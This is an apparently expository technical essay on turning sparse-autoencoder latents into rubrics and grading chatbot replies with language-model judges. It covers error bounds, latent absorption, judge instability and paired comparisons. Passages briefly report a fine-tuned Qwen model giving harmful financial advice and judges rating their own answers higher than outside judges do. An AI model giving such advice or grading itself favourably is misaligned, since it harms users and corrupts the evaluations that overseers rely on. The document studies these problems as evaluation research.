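$$S(Z) = \bigl|\,E[Y \mid Z=1] - E[Y \mid Z=0]\,\bigr|$$

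which is the gap between the average outcome of the firing texts and that of the silent ones. $S(\hat{Z})$ is the same gap between texts with and without the property. Their Proposition 3.1 is that

$$|S(\hat{Z}) - S(Z)| \le \delta, \qquad \delta = \frac{1 - \min\{\text{recall},\ \text{precision}\}}{\min\{\Pr[\hat{Z}=0],\ \Pr[Z=0]\}}$$

The proof compares the "yes" texts with the firing texts. The latent is silent on a share 1 − precision of the "yes" texts, and the annotator rejected a share 1 − recall of the firing texts. The remaining texts are the same in both groups. Because $Y$ lies between 0 and 1, its averages over the two groups differ by at most the larger of these two shares. The same argument covers the "no" texts and the silent texts, where the limit is usually smaller because most texts belong to both groups. Adding the two limits gives $\delta$, and the denominator comes from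 the second part.

To apply this to two models, let $Y$ be 1 if a reply came from A and 0 if it came from B. In the first example, 75% of the replies on which the latent fires come from A, compared with 44% of those on which it doesn't, so $S(Z)$ is 0.31. The broad rubric reduces this to 0.14, a loss of 0.17, and the narrow one reduces it to 0.24, a loss of 0.07. The proposition guarantees only that these losses don't exceed 0.98 and 0.75. The limit is loose because it covers the worst case, in which all the strays come from one model.

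The result is more useful for ruling out a reversal in direction. The separation score drops the sign, but the proof also works with the sign kept, so the direction can't flip if $\delta$ is smaller than $S(Z)$. In the example, this requires precision and recall to both be above about 0.75, but the rubric about friendly endings had a precision of only 0.50.

Guarantees like this are hard to get with the F1 scores that annotators reach. F1 lies between precision and recall, so an F1 of 0.79 means that at least one of them is 0.79 or lower. The denominator of $\delta$ can't exceed 1, so $\delta$ is at least 0.21. On news headlines, the 15 significant hypotheses of Movva and colleagues have separation scores from 0.09 to 0.26, and 14 of the scores are below 0.21. If a latent separates headlines by 0.15 and $\delta$ is 0.21, the proposition can't rule out a description that doesn't separate them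 at all.

These figures come from different datasets, however. The F1 of 0.79 is the median for the best descriptions of restaurant reviews, where the outcomes are also further apart. The significant hypotheses there separate reviews by 1.10 to 2.50 stars, or 0.28 to 0.63 when the five-star scale is converted to run from 0 to 1. These differences all exceed the minimum $\delta$ of 0.21. But that F1 comes from a balanced sample of strong and weak firings, where the denominator is at most 0.5, which raises the minimum to 0.42. To use the proposition, a researcher needs precision and recall from an ordinary sample of the texts under study.

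Movva and colleagues use the proposition mainly to justify searching thousands of latents before paying for any annotation. This order works because a faithful description of a predictive latent must also be predictive. The argument holds even though the numerical limit is too loose to certify most individual hypotheses.

### Where breadth comes from

The examples shown to the describing model have a large effect on how specific its description is. Movva and colleagues usually take positive examples from the top tenth of a latent's activations, but on Wikipedia this made the descriptions too specific. In their example, a latent that fires on European leaders in general is described as "articles about Napoleon". They therefore widened the range to the top fifth for Wikipedia and headlines, and to the top half for congressional bills.

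They say that the top tenth works better on larger datasets, but dataset size may not fully explain this. Their SAE for the five-topic Wikipedia task has 32 latents, with up to 4 active per article, so an average latent fires on roughly 1,000 of the 8,000 training articles. Their SAE for speeches has 4,096 latents, with up to 32 active per excerpt, so an average latent fires on about 900 of the 114,000 excerpts. The top tenth is therefore around 100 texts for both. But an average Wikipedia latent has to cover about an eighth of the collection, so its top texts are more likely to represent only part of what it covers.

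Another common way to choose examples is to contrast the texts with the strongest activations with random texts. Movva and colleagues found that this made no significant difference to F1, but the descriptions were more specific, with higher precision and lower recall. They attribute this to the positives, because the top texts tend to share some narrower characteristic. Random negatives might be expected to have the opposite effect, since they are so easy to reject, but the experiment changed the positives and the negatives at once, so it can't show what random negatives do alone.

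Movva and colleagues did not use this method in their experiments because it can make hypotheses too specific to predict well. But their published code uses it by default, for simplicity, so someone who runs HypotheSAEs with the default settings may get narrower descriptions than the ones in the paper.

Instructions also affect how broad a rubric is. Jiang and colleagues repeatedly ask the model for specific statements, which guards against false positives, but they never ask it to make sure that a statement covers every reply with the property. A judge that answers "no" when unsure makes the rubric narrower still in practice. Merging latents makes it broader, since one statement then has to cover several of them.

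How broad or narrow a rubric is depends first on the size of the SAE. In Movva and colleagues' example about restaurant prices, an SAE with 16 latents might have one that fires on any mention of price, while an SAE with 32 might have separate latents for high and low prices. A large SAE may have only narrower latents, such as "mentions that the cocktails were cheap during happy hour", and then no choice of examples will produce an accurate description as general as "mentions prices".

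### Tokens, tables and behaviours

Jiang and colleagues use SAEs that work on tokens, and hypotheses built on them tend to describe token-level details. Kempf and colleagues found this when they compared the stable release of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a preview version. Both of their methods detected that the preview makes more tables. The method without an SAE, in which a language model compares pairs of replies, produced the description "uses tables to present organized and structured information". The SAE-based method produced a description of Markdown table syntax, "specifically the pipe (|) and hyphen (-) characters".

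To measure this tendency, Kempf and colleagues had three language models rate every hypothesis for abstraction from 1 to 5. A score of 1 or 2 meant that the hypothesis could be checked from single tokens, 3 meant that it required a sentence or paragraph, and 4 or 5 meant that it required the whole reply. The table hypothesis averaged 3.0 in the language model's wording and 1.33 in the SAE's. Across three pairs of models, averages ranged from 3.8 to 4.3 for the language-model method and from 2.4 to 3.5 for the SAE. The SAE's hypotheses also varied more, with some about punctuation and others about behaviour.

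A concrete criterion can still be broad, though breadth is easy to confuse with abstraction. For example, "contains a comma" is very concrete, but nearly every reply meets it. The shares in the table below are the percentage of 500 held-out prompts on which a judge, shown both models' replies, found the behaviour stronger in one of them. In all six cases, the judge picked the expected model at least 95% of the time.

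| Behaviour | Language-model wording | SAE wording |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini preview uses tables | Abstraction 3.0, share 11.4% | Abstraction 1.33, share 9.2% |
| A fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B gives shorter replies | Abstraction 4.0, share 83.0% | Abstraction 3.67, share 32.7% |
| A Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice gives harmful advice | Abstraction 5.0, share 3.4% | Abstraction 5.0, share 17.2% |

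The two wordings for tables gave similar results, though their abstraction scores are far apart. Kempf and colleagues also counted Markdown tables with a pattern search and found them in 0.7% of the stable version's replies and 13.9% of the preview's, a difference of 13.2 points. Subtracting the cases in which the judge picked the wrong model leaves a difference of 10.6 points for "uses tables" and 8.4 for the wording about pipes and hyphens. Both wordings miss part of the difference, and the one closer to the tokens misses slightly more, but the gap between them is only about 11 of the 500 prompts.

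The wordings for short replies have nearly the same abstraction score but very different results. The SAE's version describes shorter answers that often conclude a thought and are "immediately followed by" the end-of-text marker. The judge may never see this marker, so the extra detail gives it a reason to answer "neither". The latent probably did respond to the marker, so a detail that makes a description faithful to the latent can also make it a poor rubric.

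The SAE's wording for harmful advice is broader. It covers advice that is counter-intuitive, potentially harmful or contrary to common best practice, while the other wording requires advice to be "unethical, dangerous, or harmful". Advice to put all your savings into a friend's start-up would meet the SAE's criterion but might not meet the other.

Kempf and colleagues also tried a method without an SAE that finds the tokens on which two models' predictions disagree most. They let both models continue from those points and had a language model describe the results. The differences were mostly about formatting, such as single or double dollar signs around formulas. So the low level of abstraction may come from searching token by token rather than from using SAEs. The headline hypotheses of Movva and colleagues fit this explanation. Their SAE works on a whole text at a time, and one of their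 hypotheses is "addresses collective human responsibility or action". Kempf and colleagues also set the SAE-based method to produce 40 hypotheses instead of ten, which probably reduced merging and so kept each hypothesis closer to its latents.

### Repairing a rubric

Widening a rubric tends to lower precision and narrowing it tends to lower recall, so the first step is to check the two separately. If recall is low, the describing model should see positive examples from a wider range of activations, including some that the annotator wrongly rejected. If precision is low, it should see the false positives as negative examples. HypoGeniC, one of the methods that Movva and colleagues compare with their own, does something similar by proposing new hypotheses from examples that the old ones got wrong. The next score should come from new texts, because the revised rubric may fit the corrected examples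 too closely.

Writing several descriptions and keeping the one with the highest F1 also helps, as the billing example shows. But F1 is not the ideal criterion for comparing two models. A wording with a large $s - f$ preserves the most of the difference between them when the behaviour is common, while a low false-positive rate matters more when it is rare. In both cases, the error rates should be about the same for the two models.

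This last condition is easy to check. The annotator can grade 100 replies from each model on which the latent does not fire. In the example where the result was reversed, about 5 of A's replies and 40 of B's would get a "yes", a gap much too large to be due to chance. The same check on replies where the latent does fire would reveal a rubric so narrow that it covers only one model's phrasing. The error rates from these checks can also be used to correct the measured rates.

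If the SAE's latents are all too specific or too general, a different SAE may help. Movva and colleagues suggest training several SAEs of different sizes and choosing latents from all of them. For headlines, they combined an SAE with 256 latents and one with 32, which improved predictions on their validation set. Training several SAEs is practical when they are small and trained on embeddings, but much harder with a reader model like Llama 3.3 70B, for which most people have to use whatever SAE someone has published.

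When a broad rubric mixes opposite cases, splitting it works better than adjusting its boundary. "The restaurant responds to a complaint" could become one question about whether the restaurant solved the problem and another about whether it refused to. Each could predict ratings even though the combined question doesn't. Splitting the hypothesis about tables, numbered sections and headings into three questions would likewise show which of them the 7.7 points came from.

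A criterion that can be checked by looking for specific tokens may not need a judge. The pattern search for Markdown tables applies the same rule to both models and takes almost no compute. It would miss a table made with spaces, but errors like this are easy to describe and test for. Someone would have to decide what counts as organised before turning "Uses tables to present organized and structured information" into a pattern search.

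### The right breadth depends on the question

So far, "too broad" and "too narrow" have meant broader or narrower than the latent, but few people who compare chatbots care about the latent itself. Movva and colleagues acknowledge that deciding what is too specific is a judgement call that depends on the researcher's needs. Jiang and colleagues suggest looking at the texts on which related latents fire and forming a hypothesis about the underlying concept, which may be broader than any of those latents.

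Broadening a rubric beyond its latent can increase the measured difference between models. The formula $(s-f)(p_A - p_B)$ doesn't account for this because it treats every "yes" on a text where the latent is silent as an error that is equally likely for both models. If the models also differ in the wider behaviour, the additional "yes" answers are part of the finding. Kempf and colleagues tested the broader hypothesis that the Gemini preview structures its replies with clear formatting, headings and distinct sections. The judge saw a difference on 87.4% of the prompts and picked the preview in 70% of those cases, a net difference of 35 points, compared with 10.6 for "uses tables".

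Which figure is more useful depends on the reader's purpose. A developer whose app can't display Markdown tables needs the narrow figure, because the broad one would greatly overstate the problem. Someone deciding whether the preview suits a conversational product would care more about the broad figure, although it is less certain on any given prompt, since the judge picked the stable version in 30% of the cases where it saw a difference. Kempf and colleagues describe this as a general trade-off between broad patterns, which are common but harder to verify, and narrow ones, which are reliable but rare. They recommend making hypotheses as abstract as possible while keeping them testable.

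A team should choose the rubric's wording before it sees the results. Two reasonable wordings of the harmful advice criterion gave shares of 3.4% and 17.2% for the same fine-tuned model, which would leave readers with very different impressions of it. A safety team worried about dangerous instructions should use the stricter criterion, and a bank that wants to avoid giving customers poor advice should use the wider one. If a team picks a wording after seeing both numbers, readers can't know whether it chose the one that fits its question or the one that supports the conclusion it wanted.

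A rubric can also predict well but be too broad to be informative. On restaurant reviews, HypoGeniC explained 2 percentage points more of the variation in ratings than HypotheSAEs. But one of its best hypotheses, which alone explained 67%, was that the reviewer "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience". Movva and colleagues point out that this practically restates the rating. A restaurant owner already knows that disappointed customers leave fewer stars, and would learn more from the billing hypothesis, even though it explains only 10%.

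## When annotator and latent disagree, which one is wrong?

Suppose a latent has the description "mentions of dogs" and the rubric asks whether a reply mentions a dog. The annotator answers "yes" for a reply that recommends a groomer for a poodle, but the latent doesn't activate. The description may be too broad, because the latent activates only on working dogs. Or the latent may activate on dogs in general but miss poodles. If the reply had been about hot dogs and the annotator had still answered "yes", the annotator would have been wrong. Each of these errors lowers F1 by the same amount but needs a different fix.

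### Latents with gaps

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied latents that seem to respond to words beginning with a given letter. Spelling makes a good test because the right answer is indisputable. In one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, latent 6510 picked out words starting with S with an F1 of 0.81, but it did not fire on "short". Another latent, 1085, fired on "short" and its variants. Setting latent 1085 to zero reduced the model's ability to name the first letter of "short" far more than zeroing any other latent. The effect disappeared once the researchers removed the part of latent 1085 that pointed in the "starts with S" direction. So the latent for "short" also carried the information about its first letter, a phenomenon Chanin and colleagues call absorption.

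Absorption follows from training an SAE to use few latents. Suppose a word's vector contains "starts with S" and "short", each with strength 1 and at right angles to each other. Two latents, one for each feature, add $1 + 1 = 2$ to the sparsity penalty. One latent that points in the combined direction reconstructs the same vector with an activation of $\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2} \approx 1.41$, which gives a smaller penalty. In an SAE that keeps only the $K$ largest latents, combining the two also frees one of the $K$ places. Jin and colleagues prove that both kinds of training favour this arrangement. Chanin and colleagues produced absorption in a simulation with four known features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one occurred only together with another, the latent for the more general feature did not activate when the specific feature was present.

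Absorption can also happen with meanings. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) gives the example of a latent for Asia that leaves out India because India has its own latent. An annotator asked about Asia would say yes to a text about India, so absorption produces apparent false positives that make the rubric look too broad. Narrowing the rubric would be the wrong response, because it would add arbitrary exceptions, as in "starts with S, except for 'short'".

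Absorption can also create a false difference between two models. Suppose both apologise in 20% of their replies, but a tenth of model A's apologies and half of model B's come with a refusal. If a latent for refusals has absorbed those apologies, the apology latent fires on 18% of A's replies and 10% of B's. An annotator who counts apologies would correctly find no difference.

Sometimes the absorbed latent still fires weakly. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, reports that this partial absorption is common. With a firing threshold of zero, the latent counts as firing on such texts, but with a higher threshold they look like false positives.

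Splitting causes similar disagreements. A large SAE may divide one concept among several narrower latents, as in the example of restaurant prices. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes how a punctuation latent might split into latents for commas, periods and question marks, with none left for punctuation in general. Chanin and colleagues found an SAE with separate latents for words starting with lowercase "l" and capital "L". If the lowercase latent is described as "starts with L", an annotator will say yes to "London" although the latent doesn't activate. A more exact description fixes this problem, but it can't fix absorption, because the exceptions there follow no rule that an annotator could apply.

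To find out whether a latent has a gap, researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier on the reader model's activations. If the probe detects the concept in a text where the latent doesn't fire, the activations contained the information and the latent missed it. *SAEBench* then checks whether another active latent points in the probe's direction. The annotator's answers could serve as training labels for such a probe. Listing the other latents that fire on the annotator's apparent false positives takes less work. If the same specific latent fires on most of them, absorption is a likely cause.

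Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and more of it in larger and sparser SAEs. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts only cases where the main latent does not activate at all and a single other latent clearly replaces it. But they tested latents for the first letters of words, and latents for hedging or flattery may miss a larger or smaller share of cases.

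### Latents that fire without the described concept

Some latents respond to several unrelated things. Suppose a latent fires on dogs and on quantities in recipes, but the describing model was given ten chat replies that were all about dogs. When the latent fires on recipes in new replies, the annotator says no. These apparent false negatives make the rubric look too narrow. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) notes, citing earlier work, that different datasets can lead to inconsistent descriptions of the same unit.

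A rubric for "a dog or a recipe quantity" would match this latent, but few people would want a combined count of how often a chatbot mentions one or the other. Separate rubrics for dogs and recipe quantities would be more useful.

Sparse training can also merge concepts that often occur together, such as apologies and refusals, into one latent. If the rubric covers only apologies, that latent may fail to fire on an apology without a refusal, or fire on a refusal without an apology.

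A single weak activation can make the latent and the annotator disagree, just as a second meaning can. Jiang and colleagues take the highest activation in each document, so a weak activation on one comma can mark a long reply as positive, while an annotator who finds nothing will say no. These cases are easy to recognise because the activations are low and the tokens have nothing in common.

| What happens | Latent | Annotator | Apparent error |
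|---|---|---|---|
| A specific latent absorbs some cases | Silent | Yes | False positive |
| The concept is split, but the description names all of it | Silent | Yes | False positive |
| The latent has several meanings, but the description names one | Fires | No | False negative |
| One token fires weakly in a long document | Fires | No | False negative |

Poor wording and careless annotation can produce either error, so the type of error alone doesn't reveal the cause.

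### How stable is a language-model judge?

A judge may change its answer because the researcher reworded the instruction. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 judges on 880 items, each with two versions of the instruction. For example, one version asks "Is this statement factually correct?" and the other asks whether the same statement is accurate.

Judges also give different answers to identical prompts, so the researchers repeated each prompt and subtracted this noise:

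$$\Delta = \text{agreement across wordings} - \text{agreement with the same wording repeated}$$

On average, rewording lowered agreement by 5.7 percentage points for judging whether a statement is true, 4.5 for choosing the better of two responses, 3.4 for choosing the more relevant of two passages, and 18.1 for rating the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5. After allowing for the possibility that models from the same company share weaknesses, only the drops for truth and coherence clearly exceeded the researchers' 2-point threshold.

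Judging whether a statement is true is the closest of these tasks to applying a rubric, because the answer is yes or no. A loss of 5.7 points means about 57 answers in 1,000 change for no good reason, nearly as many as the 60 disagreements between the annotator and the latent in the earlier example of 1,000 outputs. A rubric about dogs would probably be more stable, since most replies obviously don't mention dogs, but a rubric about tone might not be.

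The loss also varied by judge. For true or false statements, it was about 1 point for Google's Gemma 4 31B and 14 points for Mistral's Magistral Small. Larger models in the same family were not reliably more stable. Stability doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a judge that makes the same mistake under both wordings gets a perfect stability score.

The coherence task lost the most even when the researchers reduced its five levels to two, so the rating scale isn't the only problem. Coherence may be a vaguer idea than truth. If so, rubrics for vague properties need more testing than rubrics for concrete ones.

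*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) ran two judges 20 times on each of ten questions with two prompts. For several questions, the majority verdict changed with the prompt, and verdicts on already borderline questions became especially inconsistent. The sample is tiny, and one prompt also included an instruction to reason step by step, so the prompts differed in more than wording. Still, the results suggest an easy check for disputed texts, which is to rerun the judge several times and treat a split result as a sign that the case is borderline.

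### People and models using the same criteria

Replacing the judge with a person doesn't settle every dispute, because even a trained expert working alone is an imperfect reference. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of the medical benchmark HealthBench, two physicians applied the same written criteria to answers from language models. Their agreement, measured by balanced F1, was 0.756 on 911 criteria. After the researchers settled the disputes, the physicians' agreement with the final judgments was 0.858 for one and 0.898 for the other.

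On a set of English cases from HealthBench, language-model graders agreed with physicians slightly less (0.667 to 0.674) than the physicians agreed with each other (0.728).

*ResearchRubrics* (2025) found a larger gap when it tested long research reports against 2,593 written criteria. GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with people at a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and for "no") of 0.72 to 0.76, at least 12 to 17 points below the best agreement between people. When graders could also give partial credit, the scores fell by about 20 points. The paper attributes this drop to the ambiguity of partial credit, but part of it comes from having a third option. If the answers are equally common, random guessing scores 0.50 with two options and 0.33 with three.

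*Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) reports much higher agreement. GPT-5.4-mini and eight trained annotators gave the same answer on 95.4% of 3,864 rubric items. But this is raw agreement, and how much of it could be chance depends on how often the answer is yes. The same figure would give a kappa of 0.91 if both sides said yes half the time, but 0.74 if both said yes nine times in ten. All the responses came from one model, GLM-5, so the result may not hold for other models' outputs.

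Agreement on one criterion is weak evidence of agreement on another. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a comparison of five judges with clinicians in which even the best judge reproduced the human ratings for only some of eleven criteria. Combining several judges helped only a little. *AI Consilium* therefore recommends checking a judge against people separately for each criterion. A researcher with ten rubrics from ten latents should do the same, because a judge that counts tables reliably may be poor at recognising condescension.

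### Criteria that change during grading

People also change their minds about what a criterion means, which *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) calls criteria drift. Its participants needed criteria to grade a language model's outputs, but they discovered many of those criteria only by grading. Five participants added criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and also reinterpreted old ones to fit what the model did. Two had a criterion that the names a model extracted should be proper nouns. At first they rejected any output with an exception, but they later reinterpreted the rule.

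*Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) builds on this idea with a scoring tool that helps people find their criteria while reading outputs. It also notes that scoring rules must cover every input, including edge cases. So drift often improves a rubric. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) raises the harder question of whether participants refined their standards or merely reacted to the particular outputs they saw. They were more likely to add criteria about formatting and readability after seeing outputs.

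If a researcher keeps editing the rubric to remove disagreements with the latent, the rubric may come to reproduce the latent's missed cases and false activations on one set of texts. A grader's standard can also drift and bias a comparison between models. Someone who grades all of model A's replies before model B's may apply a stricter rule to B, so the replies should be graded in random order. A language-model judge that reads each reply separately doesn't drift in this way, but the standard of the researcher who edits its prompt still can.

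### When one model writes and applies the rubric

Jiang and colleagues had one model do most of the describing and judging, and Movva and colleagues used two models from the same developer. In both cases, the descriptions and the annotations may reflect the same misunderstanding.

Suppose a latent fires on numbered steps, but the model describing it labels it "condescending explanations". If the same model then grades replies and marks those with numbered steps as condescending, F1 will be very high even though the label is wrong, and readers will think the chatbot talks down to its users. Agreement with the latent can't expose this error, because the annotations and the latent both track numbered steps. A person or an unrelated model applying the same rubric probably would expose it.

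In *SAE-Audit* (2026), which uses latents to predict features of clinical trials, one language model names a latent after seeing six passages where it is active and six where it isn't. A second language model, given only that name, rates twenty passages from 0 to 10, so its ratings can't draw on the examples used to write the name. The second model should also come from a different developer, to reduce misunderstandings the two models might share.

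A related problem is self-preference, where a judge favours its own answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every judge ranked its own medical answers higher than outside judges did. Removing the rubric did not weaken the effect, and hiding which model wrote each answer removed only about 8% of it. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found the same bias when judges applied HealthBench's written criteria, though not in the Llama family. The bias was stronger on criteria that describe something bad and comparatively weak on criteria about following instructions, which are easier to verify.

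This evidence concerns the quality of answers, whereas most rubrics from latents describe what a reply contains. A rubric such as "uses a table" leaves little room for favouritism, though "gives harmful advice" leaves more. The risk also depends on which models are being compared. Jiang and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge code it had written itself, with and without an evaluation prompt, so any favouritism would mostly cancel out. It might not cancel when the same judge compares Gemini 2.5 Pro with models from other companies.

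As a safeguard, *JHealthBench-L* also reports a model's rank under a second grader when the model and the first grader share a developer. The two graders agreed on 86% of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.72.

### Where predictive power disappears

Movva and colleagues used a different kind of evidence to locate errors. In an appendix, they predict the outcome from four versions of the same texts and see where accuracy falls:

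1. the original text embeddings;
2. all the latents in the SAE;
3. the activations of the 20 selected latents;
4. yes/no annotations based on the descriptions of those 20 latents.

A drop between the embeddings and the full SAE suggests that the SAE or the dataset is too small. A drop between the full SAE and the 20 latents suggests that 20 latents are too few. A drop at the last stage suggests a problem with interpretation, which is where a rubric can go wrong.

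The loss of 0.06 in R² on restaurant reviews comes at this last stage, and accuracy falls fairly little before then. On congressional speeches, the only loss comes from reducing 4,096 latents to 20. A larger SAE did not reduce the early loss on headlines, perhaps because there were only about 14,000 headlines to train on.

For the loss on reviews, Movva and colleagues suspect some combination of imperfect descriptions, unfaithful annotation by GPT-4o-mini and the coarseness of yes/no answers.

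In the same paper, the best and worst descriptions of the same latents differed by 0.15 in R², with the same annotator and the same yes/no format, so wording alone can lower R² by much more than 0.06. GPT-4o-mini also gave yes/no annotations for the speeches, with no loss in predictive performance, so neither the annotator nor the format always causes a loss. But the speeches were used to predict party, which has only two values, while ratings have five. The strength of a complaint might help distinguish one star from two, and a yes/no answer doesn't record it.

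Further tests could separate the explanations. Converting the activations to yes or no and refitting the prediction would show how much predictive accuracy is lost to the coarse format, because no annotator is involved. Giving the same descriptions to a better annotator would then show how much of the remaining loss comes from careless annotation. Whatever is left comes from the descriptions or from latents that no description fits. Movva and colleagues make this last distinction in their theory, where a good description may not exist or may exist but not have been found.

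### Checking the disagreements

Predictive power can't show what went wrong on a particular text, so someone has to read the disputed ones. A practical procedure is:

1. Take a sample of texts where the annotator said yes and the latent was silent, and another where the annotator said no and the latent fired. Add some texts on which they agreed, and shuffle everything.
2. Have a second annotator apply the rubric without seeing the activations or the earlier answers. This should be a person or a model from another developer.
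3. Where the two annotators differ, reread the rubric. If it clearly settles the case, one annotator made a mistake. If both answers are defensible, the wording is too vague.
4. Where both annotators disagree with the latent, check how strongly it fired and on which token. For silent texts, check which related latents fired instead.
5. Revise the wording, change the threshold or drop the latent, then measure agreement again on new texts.

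Take the earlier example of 1,000 outputs, with 40 apparent false positives and 20 apparent false negatives. For a latent about dogs, the results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Disagreement | What the check finds | Texts | Probable cause | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, but silent | The second annotator says no, because the reply is about hot dogs | 8 | Annotator | Add an exclusion or use a better judge |
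| Yes, but silent | A latent for a particular breed fires instead | 20 | Latent | Keep the wording |
| Yes, but silent | The reply mentions dog food but no actual dog | 12 | Wording | Add an exclusion |
| No, but fires | The second annotator finds a dog in a long reply | 4 | Annotator | Use a more careful judge |
| No, but fires | The activation is close to zero on an unrelated word | 10 | Latent | Raise the threshold |
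| No, but fires | The activation is strong and the reply is about wolves | 6 | Wording | Decide whether wolves should count |

It is important that the sample includes texts on which the annotator and the latent agreed. If the second annotator regrades only the disagreements, F1 can't go down, because every changed answer moves towards the latent. Even coin flips would change about half of the 60 disputed answers, leaving 20 false positives and 10 false negatives, and raise F1 from 0.73 to 0.86. Regrading some of the agreements as well shows whether the second annotator is actually better.

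It's also easy to give up on a latent too soon. GPT-4o's ten descriptions of each restaurant latent varied so much that one or two failed descriptions prove little. But if agreement stays low across several new descriptions, each based on different examples, there may be no short phrase that fits, and the researcher can stop trying to explain the latent. The rubric may still be worth keeping if it describes an interesting behaviour that annotators can recognise.

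### The latent or the written concept?

Whether the rubric should include the wolves in the table depends on what the researcher wants to explain, so more checking can't answer that question.

If the aim is to explain the latent, its activations are the reference. A claim that the latent responds to dogs is wrong if the latent also fires strongly on wolves. Movva and colleagues need this standard because their guarantee extends a latent's predictive power to its description only when the annotations match the activations. Activations are also a more practical reference because the same SAE gives essentially the same numbers for the same text, while judges and physicians may give different answers.

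Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that even explaining a latent takes more than the texts that activate it. In their example, a unit responds to sentences about competition in business and finance, but amplifying it makes the model produce words about war. It takes both facts to suggest the concept, which covers phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". In their experiments, descriptions based on activating texts were generally better at predicting what activates a unit and worse at predicting how it affects the model's output. For grading replies that other models wrote, however, only what activates the unit is relevant.

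If the aim is to test a behaviour, the written concept is the standard for judging both the annotator and the latent, which was only used to find a behaviour to test. For example, if the claim is that one chatbot apologises more than another, and the latent misses apologies that come with refusals, a rubric that counts them is a better measure than the latent. Jiang and colleagues take this approach by reporting the judge's frequencies instead of the latent's.

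Nothing outside the rubric then fixes its meaning. Judges react to phrasing, people reinterpret criteria, and a researcher could keep adjusting the concept until a difference appears. Settling the wording before the main count and reporting how well independent annotators agree would reduce this risk but not remove it.

The latent's activations and the written concept can also serve as standards at different stages. Movva and colleagues use activations to choose among descriptions, then use annotations to test whether the described concept predicts the outcome on new texts. For comparing chatbots, the written concept is the better final standard because readers want to know how the chatbots behave.

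The latent remains useful when its firing rates and the annotators' labels give very different results. Suppose its firing rate is 20 percentage points higher on model A's replies than on model B's, but reliable annotators find a difference of only 1 point in the described behaviour. The models then hardly differ in that behaviour, but something in their replies still causes the difference in firing. The best place to look for it is in model A's apparent false negatives, the replies where the latent fired but the annotators said no.

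## What do the grades on new outputs show about the model?

The grades show how often a judge recognises a behaviour in a model's replies to a particular set of prompts. Grok-4, for example, offers further help 46 percentage points more often than any of nine other models, a lead too large to be due to chance. Some other published differences are only 1 or 2 points and could easily be due to chance variation in the sample. The grades can also fail to show a real difference between two models if the prompts don't elicit it.

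### One reply at a time, or two side by side?

Jiang and colleagues have the judge read one reply at a time and answer yes or no, so each model gets its own rate of yes answers. Comparing Grok-4 with the runner-up slightly understates Grok-4's margin, because the runner-up's rate is the highest of the other nine models' noisy rates and so is usually a little too high. Adding a model later takes little work, since the judge only has to read that model's replies.

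Kempf and colleagues show the judge a prompt and both models' replies, and ask which reply, if either, fits the hypothesis better. They randomize the order of the replies and don't tell the judge which model the hypothesis names. Showing both replies lets the judge grade comparative hypotheses such as "gives shorter replies", which can't be graded from a single reply. The prompt also helps the judge interpret the replies. For example, "Yes, you should do it" is a fine answer to "Should I help my friend?" but not to "Should I hurt my friend?"

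Suppose that out of $n$ prompts, the judge picks the model named in the hypothesis on $W$ and the other model on $L$. Kempf and colleagues define

$$\text{frequency } f = \frac{W+L}{n}, \qquad \text{accuracy } acc = \frac{W}{W+L}$$

Frequency is the share of prompts on which the judge picks either model, and accuracy is the share of those picks that go the expected way. The net difference combines them:

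$$d = \frac{W-L}{n} = f\,(2\,acc - 1)$$

Kempf and colleagues object to reporting only the net difference, because very different behaviours can produce the same net difference. The table applies their example to 500 prompts and adds standard errors, calculated as $\sqrt{(f-d^2)/n}$.

| | Rare, but always the same model | On every prompt, but barely favours one model |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 0.10 | 1.00 |
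| Accuracy | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Judge picks expected model / other model | 50 / 0 | 275 / 225 |
| Net difference | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Standard error | 0.013 | 0.045 |

The rare behaviour might be dangerous medical advice that only one model gives, while the common one might be a slightly chattier tone. The evidence of a difference is also much stronger for the rare behaviour, because its net difference is more than seven standard errors from zero, compared with just over two for the common one.

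Frequency is the share of prompts on which the judge picks a winner, which can differ from the share of replies that contain the behaviour. For example, on 1,000 prompts, both models might use a table on 200, only model A on 150, only model B on 50, and neither on 600. Graded separately, A uses tables in 35% of its replies and B in 25%, a difference of 10 points. If a paired judge answers "neither" when both replies have a table, the frequency is 20%, the accuracy is 75%, and the net difference is still 10 points. If the judge instead picks a winner on the 200 prompts where both use tables, and picks A on 150 of them, the frequency is 40% and the net difference is 20 points.

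Kempf and colleagues encourage their judge to pick a winner. It must work through four tie-breakers, such as preferring the reply with more explicit signs of the behaviour, before it may answer "neither". A net difference of 20 points from paired grading may therefore mean less than a 20-point difference from separate grading.

### What the judges found in ordinary chat

Jiang and colleagues found that Grok-4 led GPT-5 by 46.3 points in offering further help. A version of Qwen3-235B came second to Grok-4 on two other behaviors, trailing by 20.4 points in adding disclaimers about its information and by 19.3 points in admitting that it had misunderstood the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a larger lead, 50.9 points, in opening with phrases such as "Of course!"

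These figures would be more informative with both models' rates included. A 46.3-point lead could mean 50% against about 4%, making the behaviour almost unique to Grok-4, or 95% against about 49%, making it common in both.

A correct grade can also reflect the data rather than the model. The judge found corrupted characters in GPT-OSS-120B's replies 35.4 points more often than in the runner-up's. The model may have produced them, or software may have corrupted its unusual punctuation when saving the replies. Someone would have to inspect the original output before attributing the corrupted characters to the model.

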